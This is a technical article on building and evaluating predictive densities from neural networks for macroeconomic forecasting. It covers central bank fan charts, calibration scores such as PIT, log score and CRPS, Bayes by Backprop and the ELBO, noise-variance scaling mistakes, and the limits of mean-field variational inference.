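# Predictive densities from neural networks for economic time series: Monte Carlo dropout and variational Bayesian networks

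## What a predictive density is and how its calibration is measured

A predictive density is the probability distribution that a forecasting model assigns to a value not yet observed, such as next quarter's inflation rate. It gives a point forecast (its mean or median) as well as the probability of outcomes such as inflation above 3%. Economists have built predictive densities from linear models for decades, but a neural network trained in the usual way gives only a point forecast. Two machine learning methods produce a full distribution. Bayes by Backprop learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network during forecasting, so that repeated runs give different forecasts. Either method can produce a distribution that is too wide or too narrow, so forecasters use well-established tools to check it against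 what later happens in the economy.

### Why a central bank wants more than a number

Interest rates affect the economy with a long delay, and high inflation does different harm from a recession, so rate-setters have to consider more than the most likely outcome. Policymakers also weigh the range of alternatives, their likelihood and their potential costs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (July 2026). To estimate that range, the Federal Reserve takes the projections that private and government forecasters released each summer from 2006 to 2025 and computes their root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss). It treats one such error on either side of a projection as a band with about a 70% chance of containing the outcome. For GDP growth, the error is 1.7 percentage points for the current year, 1.8 for the next and 2.2 for the year after.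 If a policymaker projects 3% growth this year, the band therefore runs from 1.3% to 4.7%.

The width of these bands reflects a twenty-year average, whatever the current state of the economy, and the bands are symmetric even when the risks are not. The Federal Reserve addresses both problems by asking each participant whether uncertainty is higher or lower than usual and whether the risks lean up or down.

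The Bank of England publishes a similar picture, the fan chart, in which shaded bands widen around a central forecast. A review by Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, recommended retiring the chart and using more scenarios, and Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected the reactions of academics and analysts who follow the Bank. The Bank's April 2026 report then contained three scenarios and no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, defended the fan chart as a display of plausible outcomes. He attributed its poor reputation to a central forecast and a skew that were sometimes wrong, and to the mixing of past errors with ad hoc judgement. He also argued that scenarios cannot supply a baseline probability distribution, which seems correct, since a scenario has no probability attached.

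The Bank of England's fan charts have a better record than their reputation suggests. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found them relatively well calibrated for inflation, though less so for GDP growth. Quantile regressions, which estimate chosen percentiles of the outcome directly from data, beat them in some respects, especially in the tails. A model that estimates the width of its bands from data might therefore improve on the fan charts.

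Macroeconomic data are scarce. The official quarterly series for US GDP begins in 1947, so it has only a little over 300 observations, while more than a hundred monthly indicators might help forecast it. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a network that takes 130 inputs. Even with a single hidden layer of 50 units, such a network has 6,601 parameters. Linear models already overfit when the number of predictors approaches the number of observations, fitting noise in the sample and forecasting badly outside it.

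The predictors also move together. Employment, orders and production all fall in a recession, so 130 series contain far less information than 130 independent series would. The usual linear solution is the dynamic factor model (DFM), which treats each indicator as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus its own noise, and lets the factors evolve over time. A forecaster then needs only those few factors. DFMs are a standard tool for nowcasting, which means forecasting the current quarter before its official figure appears, and they are hard to beat. When Chi and colleagues forecast US unemployment a month ahead, shrinkage (a penalty that pulls a model's coefficients towards zero) was essential, while nonlinearity, which neural networks add, brought only limited gains.

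Two more features of the data matter for densities in particular. First, the size of shocks changes over time. US growth was much steadier from the mid-1980s to 2007 than before, and in the spring of 2020 GDP fell at an annual rate of roughly 30%. Second, statistical agencies revise their figures, often years later. A test that uses today's database gives a model information that no forecaster had at the time, and a score can depend on which version of GDP is used as the outcome. Chi and colleagues leave revisions out of their exercise and call it "deliberately stylized" partly for that reason.

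### From one number to a distribution

A neural network is a function f(x,w) that turns inputs x, here economic indicators, into a forecast using adjustable weights w. In the simplest useful case, a hidden layer computes h = g(Ax + b), where A and b hold weights and g is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each element, and an output layer returns a weighted sum of the elements of h. Deeper networks repeat the hidden step. Without g, the network would reduce to a linear regression. Training searches for the weights that minimize the squared error over past data, Σ(y_t − f(x_t,w))². It produces one set of weights, ŵ, so the forecast for any new x is a single number, f(x,ŵ), which approximates the average outcome given those inputs. Training with absolute error instead gives a forecast of the median, and training with the pinball loss, a tilted version of absolute error, gives a forecast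 of whichever percentile the forecaster chooses.

The simplest way to build a predictive density is to assume that outcomes are normally distributed around f(x,ŵ) and estimate their spread from past errors. Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo (2019), in *Density Forecasting*, call this the easiest method but note that it treats the estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. This can badly distort the density when the sample is small. One remedy is to re-estimate the model on many resampled versions of the data. Another is Bayesian inference, which Monte Carlo dropout and variational Bayesian networks both aim to perform.

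A Bayesian forecaster replaces the single ŵ with a distribution over weights. The starting point is a prior, p(w), which states before any data arrive which weights are plausible. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, and it does the same work as shrinkage. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data D:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The term p(D|w), the likelihood, is the probability of the observed data if the weights were w. The left-hand side is the posterior. It gives each setting of the weights a share of belief according to how well that setting fits the data and how plausible it was to begin with. The predictive density for a new outcome y averages over all of them:

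p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The term p(y|x,w) inside the integral is the density the outcome would have if w were exactly right. It is usually a normal distribution with mean f(x,w) and variance s².

In practice, a computer does the averaging by simulation. It draws a set of weights from the posterior, computes f(x,w), adds a random error with variance s², and repeats these steps a few thousand times. The simulated outcomes approximate the predictive density. Leaving out the random error gives a distribution of forecasts instead of outcomes, and this mistake is easy to make because the result still looks like a density.

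Drawing from the posterior is hard for a neural network because, unlike the posterior of a linear regression with a convenient prior, it has no exact formula. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets draws by proposing random steps through the space of weights and accepting or rejecting each one according to how plausible the new weights are relative to the old. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Only ratios matter, so the constant p(D), which is hard to compute, cancels. The chain can take too long to explore the posterior, however. Bassetti and colleagues show one with too small a step that stays around one of two peaks for all 500 iterations. Variational methods avoid this random search by fitting a simple distribution q(w) to approximate the posterior, and Monte Carlo dropout gets its draws by randomly switching off units in the network.

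### Noise uncertainty and weight uncertainty

The variance of the predictive density has two parts. If s² does not depend on the weights, then

Var(y|x,D) = s² + Var[f(x,w)]

where the second variance runs over the posterior. The first term is noise uncertainty, the variation in the outcome that would remain if the forecaster knew the right weights. The second is weight uncertainty, which comes from not knowing them. More data reduce weight uncertainty and leave the noise where it was.

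For linear regression, Bassetti and colleagues give the exact predictive density, a Student-t distribution with squared scale s²(1 + x′Vx). The 1 represents the noise and x′Vx represents uncertainty about the parameters, where V measures how imprecisely the data determine the coefficients. This second term grows as x moves away from the conditions in the sample. With k predictors, n observations and a weak prior, it averages k/n over the sample. For 300 quarters of data and five predictors, that is less than 2% of the noise variance, so omitting it would make little difference. With 75 predictors, it rises to 25%.

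Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points and the weight standard deviation, which measures the spread in the forecast due to uncertainty about the network's weights, is 0.3. The variances, 0.36 and 0.09, sum to 0.45, so the total standard deviation is 0.67. Now suppose a forecaster runs the network many times with different weights, measures the spread of the forecasts, and publishes a band of plus or minus two weight standard deviations, labelled 95%. The band extends 0.6 points either side of the centre, which is only 0.89 total standard deviations. A normally distributed outcome falls within that distance of its mean about 63% of the time, so about 37% of outcomes fall outside the band instead of the intended 5%.

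Leaving out the weight uncertainty instead of the noise does much less damage. A forecaster who does so and publishes plus or minus 1.2 points covers about 93% of outcomes. The log of the density at the outcome, a standard measure of quality, averages −1.02 for a normal density with the full variance of 0.45, −1.03 with the noise variance alone and −2.22 with the weight variance alone. These numbers depend on the ratio chosen between noise and weight variance, and the ranking would reverse for a network that had to forecast from inputs unlike anything in its sample. But for ordinary forecasts of noisy series, leaving out the noise is a much more serious error.

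The Federal Reserve points out that its policymakers' projections differ from one another by much less than the typical forecast error over the past twenty years. Agreement among forecasters is not evidence of accuracy, and neither is agreement among a network's random draws.

The noise variance can also change over time. In a model with stochastic volatility, the logarithm of s² follows a random process, for instance last quarter's value plus a small random change, and the forecaster estimates its path along with the model's other unknowns. The density therefore widens after a run of large errors and narrows again in quiet periods. Such models are a strong benchmark for any network. According to *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, linear models that forecast several variables from their joint past do about as well as quantile regression on tail risks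 once they have stochastic volatility. Although their one-step densities are symmetric, the forecast risk of a slump varies more than the forecast chance of a boom, because the variance tends to rise when the mean falls.

### Checking the density against what happened

We observe only one outcome for GDP growth in a given quarter, never its true density, so evaluating density forecasts requires a series of forecasts and outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) set out the terms that most of the field now uses. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 20% chance should happen about a fifth of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the densities are, regardless of the outcomes. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. Elaborate models guarantee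 neither property. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, stresses that a more flexible model can represent more distributions but may still estimate none of them correctly from limited data, and that Bayesian methods remain sensitive to the prior and the quality of the approximation.

Coverage is the simplest check. For intervals running from l_t to u_t over n forecasts it is

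coverage = (1/n) Σ 1(l_t ≤ y_t ≤ u_t)

where 1(·) equals one if the statement is true and zero otherwise. Set against the stated level, it exposes the overconfident band in the worked example at once. It takes no account of where inside the band the outcomes fall, or of how far outside it the misses lie. A forecaster could even score a perfect 95% with absurdly wide intervals nineteen times out of twenty and an absurdly narrow one the twentieth, which is why researchers report average width next to coverage. Short samples are the other trouble. Over 40 quarters a flawless 95% band misses anywhere from zero to four times with a probability of about 95%, so an observed coverage of 90% and one of 100% are both consistent with perfect calibration.

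The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole density. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the realised value:

PIT_t = F_t(y_t)

where F_t(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance to growth of 1.5% or less, and growth came in at 1.5%, the PIT is 0.3. For calibrated densities the PITs spread evenly between zero and one, and a histogram of them is flat. Its shape helps to diagnose a failure. A hump in the middle means that the densities are too wide, a U shape often means that they are too narrow, and a slope means bias. In the worked example, the density built from weight spread alone would put about 28% of outcomes in its lowest tenth and another 28% in its highest.

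A flat PIT histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. Gneiting and colleagues show this with a simulation in which four forecasters all produce histograms that look flat. In each of 10,000 rounds, they draw a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct density. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The "unfocused" forecaster blends the correct density with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The fourth, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random among three wrong densities: one shifted up by half a unit, one shifted down by half a unit, and one that is too wide.

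| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Average log score (higher is better) | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage cannot tell the four apart either. Width can, and so can the two scores in the last columns.

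Wallis, an econometrician, objected in *Evaluating density forecasts* that the example is unrealistic in some respects for time-series forecasting and is a weak basis for calling the usual checks inadequate. The objection has some merit, because μ is drawn afresh every round in the simulation, whereas real growth is persistent. A forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution of GDP growth would get runs of low PITs in recessions and high PITs in recoveries, and a test of whether successive PITs are independent would catch that. Bassetti and colleagues therefore recommend testing the PITs of one-step-ahead forecasts for independence as well as uniformity. But an independence test has limited power with a few dozen quarters of data, so the case for adding scores holds even if Wallis is right about the example.

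The log score is the log of the predictive density at the realised value:

log score = log p_t(y_t)

A higher log score is better here, though many statisticians, including Gneiting, Bassetti and their colleagues, reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty. The score rewards both calibration and sharpness, and forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a density other than the one they believe. The difference between two models' average log scores also estimates which model is closer to the true density, which cannot be observed. In the worked example, the loss of 1.2 means that the full density typically puts about e^1.2, or 3.3, times as much probability near the outcome as the density from weight spread alone.

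The weak point of the log score is its sensitivity to extreme outcomes. If the outcome in that example lands 2 points from the centre, or three total standard deviations, the full density scores about −5 and the narrow one about −22. One such quarter can decide a comparison over ten years. Some economists would call that a virtue, since a density that all but rules out what then happens has failed. Because of this sensitivity, an average log score should come with a plot of the score over time, or at least a second average without the extreme quarters.

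The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is gentler. It measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome, which it treats as a step from zero to one at y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1(z ≥ y))² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, the units are those of the variable, and for a point forecast the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. The second form is handy for neural networks, because a computer can evaluate it directly from simulated draws without a formula for the density.

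CRPS penalises overconfidence only mildly. In the worked example, the full density has an expected CRPS of 0.38 and the density from weight spread alone has one of 0.42, only about 10% worse, even though its 95% band misses the outcome more than a third of the time. For the outcome 2 points from the centre, the two scores are 1.6 and 1.8. A researcher who reports only CRPS could therefore make a badly overconfident network look almost adequate. CRPS also rewards a well-placed centre, so a model with accurate point forecasts and poor intervals can score better than one with poor point forecasts and accurate intervals.

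Small differences between models in any of these scores may be due to chance. The usual test, due to Diebold and Mariano, divides the average difference between two models' scores by an estimate of its standard error, which has to allow for economic forecast errors often being correlated from one period to the next. An average difference more than about two standard errors from zero counts as significant. In a sample of 40 quarters that includes the pandemic, the standard error is large, and the average log score may depend mostly on how wide each model's density happened to be in the spring of 2020.

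## Bayes by Backprop: learning a distribution over the weights with the evidence lower bound

The posterior of a network's weights is hard to compute because of p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. This constant, which statisticians call the evidence, is the probability of the observed data averaged over every setting of the weights, with the prior deciding how much each setting counts:

p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw

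For the earlier network with 130 inputs, this integral has 6,601 dimensions. In a linear regression with a normal prior, the log of the integrand is quadratic in the coefficients, so the integral has a closed form. A network passes its weights through the nonlinear function g and multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, so its integral has no closed form. Integrating numerically on a grid is also infeasible, because even two points per weight would require 2^6601 points.

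MCMC does not require computing p(D), but it can be extremely slow. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran an accurate form of MCMC on an image classifier, which took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search through a family of simple distributions for the one, q(w), closest to the posterior. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp brought the idea to neural networks in 1993 to keep networks simple by penalizing the information needed to describe their weights. Alex Graves adapted it in 2011 to training on small batches of data, though his gradient estimates were biased. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed the bias and named their algorithm Bayes by Backprop, after backpropagation,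 the standard procedure for computing how a network's loss responds to each weight.

### The evidence lower bound as a training loss

Let q(w) be any distribution over the weights. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(w|D)

which holds for every w. Take logs, then add and subtract log q(w):

log p(D) = [log p(D|w) + log p(w) − log q(w)] + [log q(w) − log p(w|D)]

Now average both sides over weights drawn from q, writing E_q for that average. The left side does not contain w, so averaging leaves it alone:

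log p(D) = E_q[log p(D|w) + log p(w) − log q(w)] + E_q[log q(w) − log p(w|D)]

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior. It measures how far apart two distributions are, and it equals zero if they are identical and is positive otherwise. The term before it is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. So

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q‖p(w|D))

Because the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, hence the name. Nobody can compute log p(D) or the divergence from the posterior for a network of useful size, but the ELBO depends only on the likelihood, the prior and q, which all have formulas. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any change in q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Maximising the ELBO therefore finds the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the posterior, without computing the posterior.

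Grouping the terms differently shows what the training balances:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q‖p(w))

The first term is the data fit, the log-likelihood averaged over the weights that q produces. From it the ELBO subtracts a penalty for moving away from the prior. If q gives a weight a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the penalty for that weight is

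log(τ/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2τ²) − ½

The part with μ² is ordinary shrinkage. The part with log(τ/σ) has no counterpart in ordinary training. It grows without limit as σ falls to zero, so near-certainty about a weight brings a large penalty. The data-fit term favors a smaller σ for weights that matter, because random variation in them makes the forecasts worse.

A regression with one weight shows how the ELBO balances the data fit against the penalty. Suppose the forecast is wx, the prior on w is standard normal, and the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance, Σx²/s², is 24. Ignoring terms without σ, the data fit contributes −12σ² to the ELBO and the penalty contributes log σ − σ²/2. The sum peaks at σ² = 1/25, so σ = 0.2, which is exactly the posterior standard deviation because the posterior in this model is itself normal. A neural network's posterior is not normal, so some divergence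 between it and the normal approximation always remains.

The divergence also averages over q instead of over the posterior. It therefore increases sharply when q puts probability on weights that have almost no posterior probability, but only slightly when q misses weights that are plausible under the posterior. As a result, variational fits tend to be too narrow in weight space.

### The algorithm

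Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own normal distribution and treat the weights as independent of one another, an arrangement that the literature calls mean-field. Training then adjusts the μ and σ of every weight by gradient descent on the negative ELBO. This raises a technical problem. The loss is an average over random draws from q, and μ and σ are the parameters of that same q, so the algorithm has to work out how a random draw responds to a change in the distribution it comes from. The answer, which most of the literature calls the reparameterisation trick, is to take the randomness from a separate source:

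w = μ + σε, where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution

Because ε does not depend on μ or σ, the weight w is a smooth function of both. Raising μ by a small amount raises w by the same amount, and raising σ by a small amount changes w by ε times as much. To keep σ positive, the algorithm stores an unrestricted number ρ and computes σ = log(1 + e^ρ). Each training step then runs as follows:

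1. Draw one ε for every weight.
2. Compute the weights, w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the loss f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D|w).
4. Compute the gradient for the mean, ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ, and the gradient for ρ, (∂f/∂w) · ε/(1 + e^−ρ) + ∂f/∂ρ.
5. Move μ and ρ a small step against their gradients.

The term ∂f/∂w is the gradient that ordinary backpropagation already computes, so the method needs little new code.

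Suppose a weight has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, and the error on the data is lowest at w = 0.5. A draw of ε = 1.5 gives w = 0.8, where the error might rise with w at a rate of 2. The data then contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the gradient for σ, which lowers σ during training. A draw of ε = −1.5 gives w = 0.2, where the error falls with w at the same rate. The contribution to the gradient for σ is (−2) × (−1.5), again 3, while the two contributions to the gradient for μ cancel. The log q(w) part of the loss contributes −1/σ, or −5, which raises σ. Apart from the influence of the prior, training settles where the contributions from the data and log q(w) cancel on average. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, estimate the gradient from a single random draw per step, while Blundell and colleagues tried between one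 and ten.

Step 3 evaluates the prior only at the drawn weights, so it works for priors whose KL divergence has no closed-form formula. This let Blundell and colleagues use a prior that mixes two normal distributions centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow, which pulls most weights close to zero but leaves a few free to be large. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 and 1.5 as default standard deviations. Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's parameters during training and got worse results. They suspected that the prior's few parameters quickly adapt to the poor weights at the start of training and then keep the network near those weights.

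Networks usually train on small batches of data, so the penalty must be divided among them. With M batches, Graves's scheme adds 1/M of the penalty to each batch's loss, so that one pass through the data counts it once. Adding the whole penalty to every batch would count it M times. Blundell and colleagues preferred an uneven split, giving batch i the share 2^(M−i)/(2^M − 1), so that the first batch takes about half the penalty, the next about a quarter, and the last almost none.

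Storing μ and ρ for each weight doubles the parameter count, from 6,601 to 13,202 in the network with 130 inputs. Németh and Hadházi (2024), in *Generating density nowcasts for U.S. GDP growth with deep learning*, expect the doubling to hurt point forecasts when data are scarce. The risk is smaller than the count suggests, because the extra parameters add noise to the network without letting it fit new shapes, and the penalty keeps poorly determined weights near the prior. In a network with 2.4 million weights that recognises handwritten digits, Blundell and colleagues removed the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of |μ| to σ, and the error rate rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

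Forecasting follows the simulation described earlier, random error included, except that the weights come from q instead of the posterior.

Most of the 2015 evidence was about accuracy. On the handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, Bayes by Backprop had an error rate of 1.32% with the two-part prior and 2.04% with an ordinary normal prior, compared with 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for plain training.

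The one regression experiment had a single input x and a wavy curve:

y = x + 0.3 sin(2π(x + ε)) + 0.3 sin(4π(x + ε)) + ε

where ε is a small normal error. Blundell and colleagues fitted an ordinary network and a Bayes by Backprop network to points from part of the x axis and plotted each network's median forecast with its interquartile range. Where there were no data, the ordinary network's band shrank to nothing around one arbitrary curve, while the Bayesian network's band spread out. That picture did much to sell the method as a source of honest uncertainty. It contains no coverage rate or log score, however, so it shows that the band widens in the right places without showing that it has the right width.

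### What squared error assumes about the noise

In the regression case, the data-fit term needs a distribution for the outcome around the network's forecast. With normal noise of variance s², the log-likelihood of n observations is

log p(D|w) = −(n/2) log(2πs²) − (1/(2s²)) Σ(y_t − f(x_t,w))²

so the negative ELBO is

E_q[Σ(y_t − f(x_t,w))²]/(2s²) + KL(q‖p(w)) + (n/2) log(2πs²)

If s² is fixed, the last term is constant and training can ignore it. The loss is then squared error plus the penalty, and many programs use this loss. The factor 1/(2s²) sets the weight of the squared error relative to the penalty. Leaving it out still implies a value of s², which the programmer can find by matching the loss to the formula.

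Minimizing the sum of squared errors plus the KL penalty sets 1/(2s²) = 1, which implies a noise variance s² of 1/2. Minimizing the mean squared error plus the same penalty sets 1/(2s²) = 1/n, which implies s² = n/2. With 200 observations, that is a noise variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Loss | Implied noise variance s² | Implied noise standard deviation for 200 observations in batches of 20 |
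|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors + KL | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| Mean of squared errors + KL/n | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| Mean over each batch of B observations + KL/M | B/2 | 3.2 |
| Mean of squared errors + KL | n/2 | 10 |

The noise standard deviation s is in the units of the target variable. If the forecaster has rescaled the target to have a variance of one, setting s² = 1/2 means assuming that the predictors explain half of its variation, a reasonable guess for many economic series. A standard deviation of 10 is far too large on that scale. It is also too large for quarterly US GDP growth in percent, where it is about fifteen times the noise standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points implied by the DFM that Németh and Hadházi use as a benchmark.

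This mistake changes the forecasts as well as their spread. Take one predictor with a variance of one, 200 quarters of data and a standard normal prior on its weight. With the DFM's noise variance of about 0.42, the weight's posterior standard deviation is 0.05. With s² = 100, it is 0.58, and the weight's mean shrinks by a third towards zero because the algorithm treats the 200 quarters as if they were almost uninformative.

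A second mistake, leaving the noise out of the predictive density, can hide this one. Németh and Hadházi train on 200 quarters with the mean squared error as the ELBO's fit term, then build the density by smoothing the network's outputs over many draws of the weights, without adding noise. If their program left the penalty at full size, the assumed noise standard deviation was 10. In the one-predictor example, the draws alone would then have a spread of 0.58, close to the true noise of 0.65. The density would look sensible, but its width would come from the prior and the sample size. It would shrink with a tighter prior or a longer sample, even if GDP growth stayed just as noisy.

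Adding the noise back at forecast time is therefore also a check on the loss. The forecaster has to add noise with the same variance s² that the training assumed. If s were 10, the 95% band for GDP growth would run about 20 percentage points either side of the centre, which is clearly too wide.

It is better to estimate s². If the program keeps the term (n/2) log(2πs²) and optimizes s² with the other parameters, the ELBO is highest where s² equals the squared error averaged over the data and the draws from q. For a flexible network this estimate can be too small, because errors on the training data understate errors on new data. A held-out sample gives a better estimate. In their regression tests, Izmailov and colleagues used a more flexible design, which adds a second output to the network so that the noise level can vary with the inputs.

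### What independent weights cost

With s² set correctly, the largest remaining approximation in Bayes by Backprop is the independence of the weights. The best independent fit gives each weight a variance of one over the matching diagonal entry of the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026, *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*). If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, that entry is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.26, so each fitted variance is 0.19. This is the variance that one weight would have if the other were known. It is small because the posterior forms a long, narrow ridge and the fit has to stay inside it.

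The predictive variance due to the weights depends on the inputs. For an input of (1,1), the forecast is the sum of the two weights, which has an exact variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The independent fit gives 0.38, a tenth of the exact value. For (1,−1), the forecast is the difference between the weights, which has an exact variance of 0.2. The independent fit again gives 0.38, almost twice the exact value.

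Two weights have a strong positive correlation in the posterior if their predictors usually move in opposite directions, as payroll growth and the change in the unemployment rate do. An input of (1, −1), with employment rising and unemployment falling, is an ordinary expansion. The sample contains many such quarters, so it determines the difference between the weights well. An input of (1, 1), where both rise, is rare, so the sample determines the sum of the weights poorly. The independent fit ignores the correlation and therefore overstates uncertainty in ordinary conditions and badly understates it in unusual ones.

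Odgers and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for linear regression with a known noise variance and a prior that treats all weights alike. Averaged over inputs like those in the training data, the independent fit never gives a smaller variance than the exact posterior. Across the principal directions of the posterior, the ratio of fitted to exact variance averages exactly one, as in the example, where the two ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. A network with many directions in which the variance is too small must therefore have others in which it is far too large. In an extreme case with many dimensions, the fit does not reduce the predictive variance below the prior's.

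An error in the weight variance does more damage to a density forecast when the weights account for more of its width. In the earlier example, with a noise variance of 0.36 and a weight variance of 0.09, overstating the weight variance by a factor of 1.9 raises the total standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.73, and understating it by a factor of ten lowers the total to 0.61. Neither error would ruin a forecast in a normal quarter. In a quarter unlike any in the sample, weight uncertainty should dominate, and a tenfold understatement would make the forecast much too narrow.

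Nonlinear networks have a related problem. A sensible model should be confident near two clusters of data and less confident in the gap between them. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They proved that independent normal weights cannot produce this pattern along certain line segments in input space, such as one through the origin. At any point on the segment nearer the origin than both ends, the variance of the network's forecast is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the clusters are at the ends and the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1 at both, its standard deviation at such a point cannot exceed about 0.14.

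The reason lies in the output layer. With the first-layer weights held fixed, the variance of the forecast is the variance of the constant plus, for each hidden unit, the variance of its output weight times its squared activation. Each activation is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its square is convex, and so is the sum. Between two points, the variance can therefore dip but cannot rise above the straight line joining its values there. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, and negative ones could keep the variance low at both clusters while letting it rise between them. Randomness in the first layer complicates the argument and gives the weaker bound. If Monte Carlo dropout is not applied to the inputs, the first layer is fixed, and Foong and colleagues proved that the whole variance is convex.

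Exact inference does not have this defect. On an artificial dataset with two clusters, MCMC gave much greater uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the data, and so did the exact solution for an infinitely wide network. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop with independent weights gave no more uncertainty in the gap than at the data.

Extra layers remove the limit in principle, since Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers both methods can approximate any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. But training did not find these solutions. In deeper networks the fitted distributions were still often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, much like the linear case. Maximising the ELBO destroyed the right uncertainty in the gap even when training started from weights that gave it.

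They also tested the consequences on a ship-engine dataset with 11,934 observations and 14 inputs. Each model started with five observations and was given 50 more, one at a time, each being the one it was least certain about. With the infinitely wide network, this cut the error on new data to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for observations chosen at random. With one hidden layer and independent weights, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about the same as forecasting zero every time. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random.

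The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same theorems. In its experiment, a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained with standard variational inference, showed greater uncertainty between clusters, while a network with one hidden layer showed little increase. Depth can therefore help, but Foong and colleagues tested whether the approximation matches the exact posterior, which is harder than showing some extra uncertainty. Economists with a few hundred observations also have good reason to use shallow networks, for which the limits are best established.

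The obvious fix is to let the weights correlate. A full covariance matrix for 6,601 weights would have almost 22 million distinct entries, so researchers use structures with fewer parameters. Borgohain and colleagues give q the covariance matrix BB′ + D², where B has only a few columns and D is diagonal. As in the DFM, the weights share a few factors and each also varies independently. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each layer's weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learns distributions over those. For a layer with 130 inputs and 50 units, independent weights need 13,000 parameters. Two thin matrices with five columns each, and a mean and a variance for every entry, would need 1,800, and the resulting weights would be correlated.

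However, a richer q is harder to train. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) fitted a regression with ten weights whose exact posterior is known. The KL divergence from that posterior to the fit was 3.2 with independent weights and 1.7 with one shared direction of variation. It then rose to 3.8 with two directions and 4.2 with four, before falling to 0.8 with ten. Since each family contains the one before it, the increases must come largely from the fitting. Le Folgoc and colleagues report that standard gradient training has convergence problems even on simple tests like this.

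### Down-weighting the penalty

Many researchers who train variational networks depart from the ELBO derived above by multiplying its KL penalty by a factor λ below one, because this gives better forecasts. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists λ values of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10 from some papers and between 0.00001 and 0.001 from another.

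*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) shows that multiplying the penalty by λ is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 1/λ. With λ = 1/10, training treats each observation as if it had occurred ten times, so 200 quarters count as 2,000. For normal noise, this has the same effect on q as replacing s² with λs². The loss that combines mean squared error with a full penalty instead raises the assumed noise variance. If the true noise variance of GDP growth is 0.42, assuming 100 amounts to a λ of about 240.

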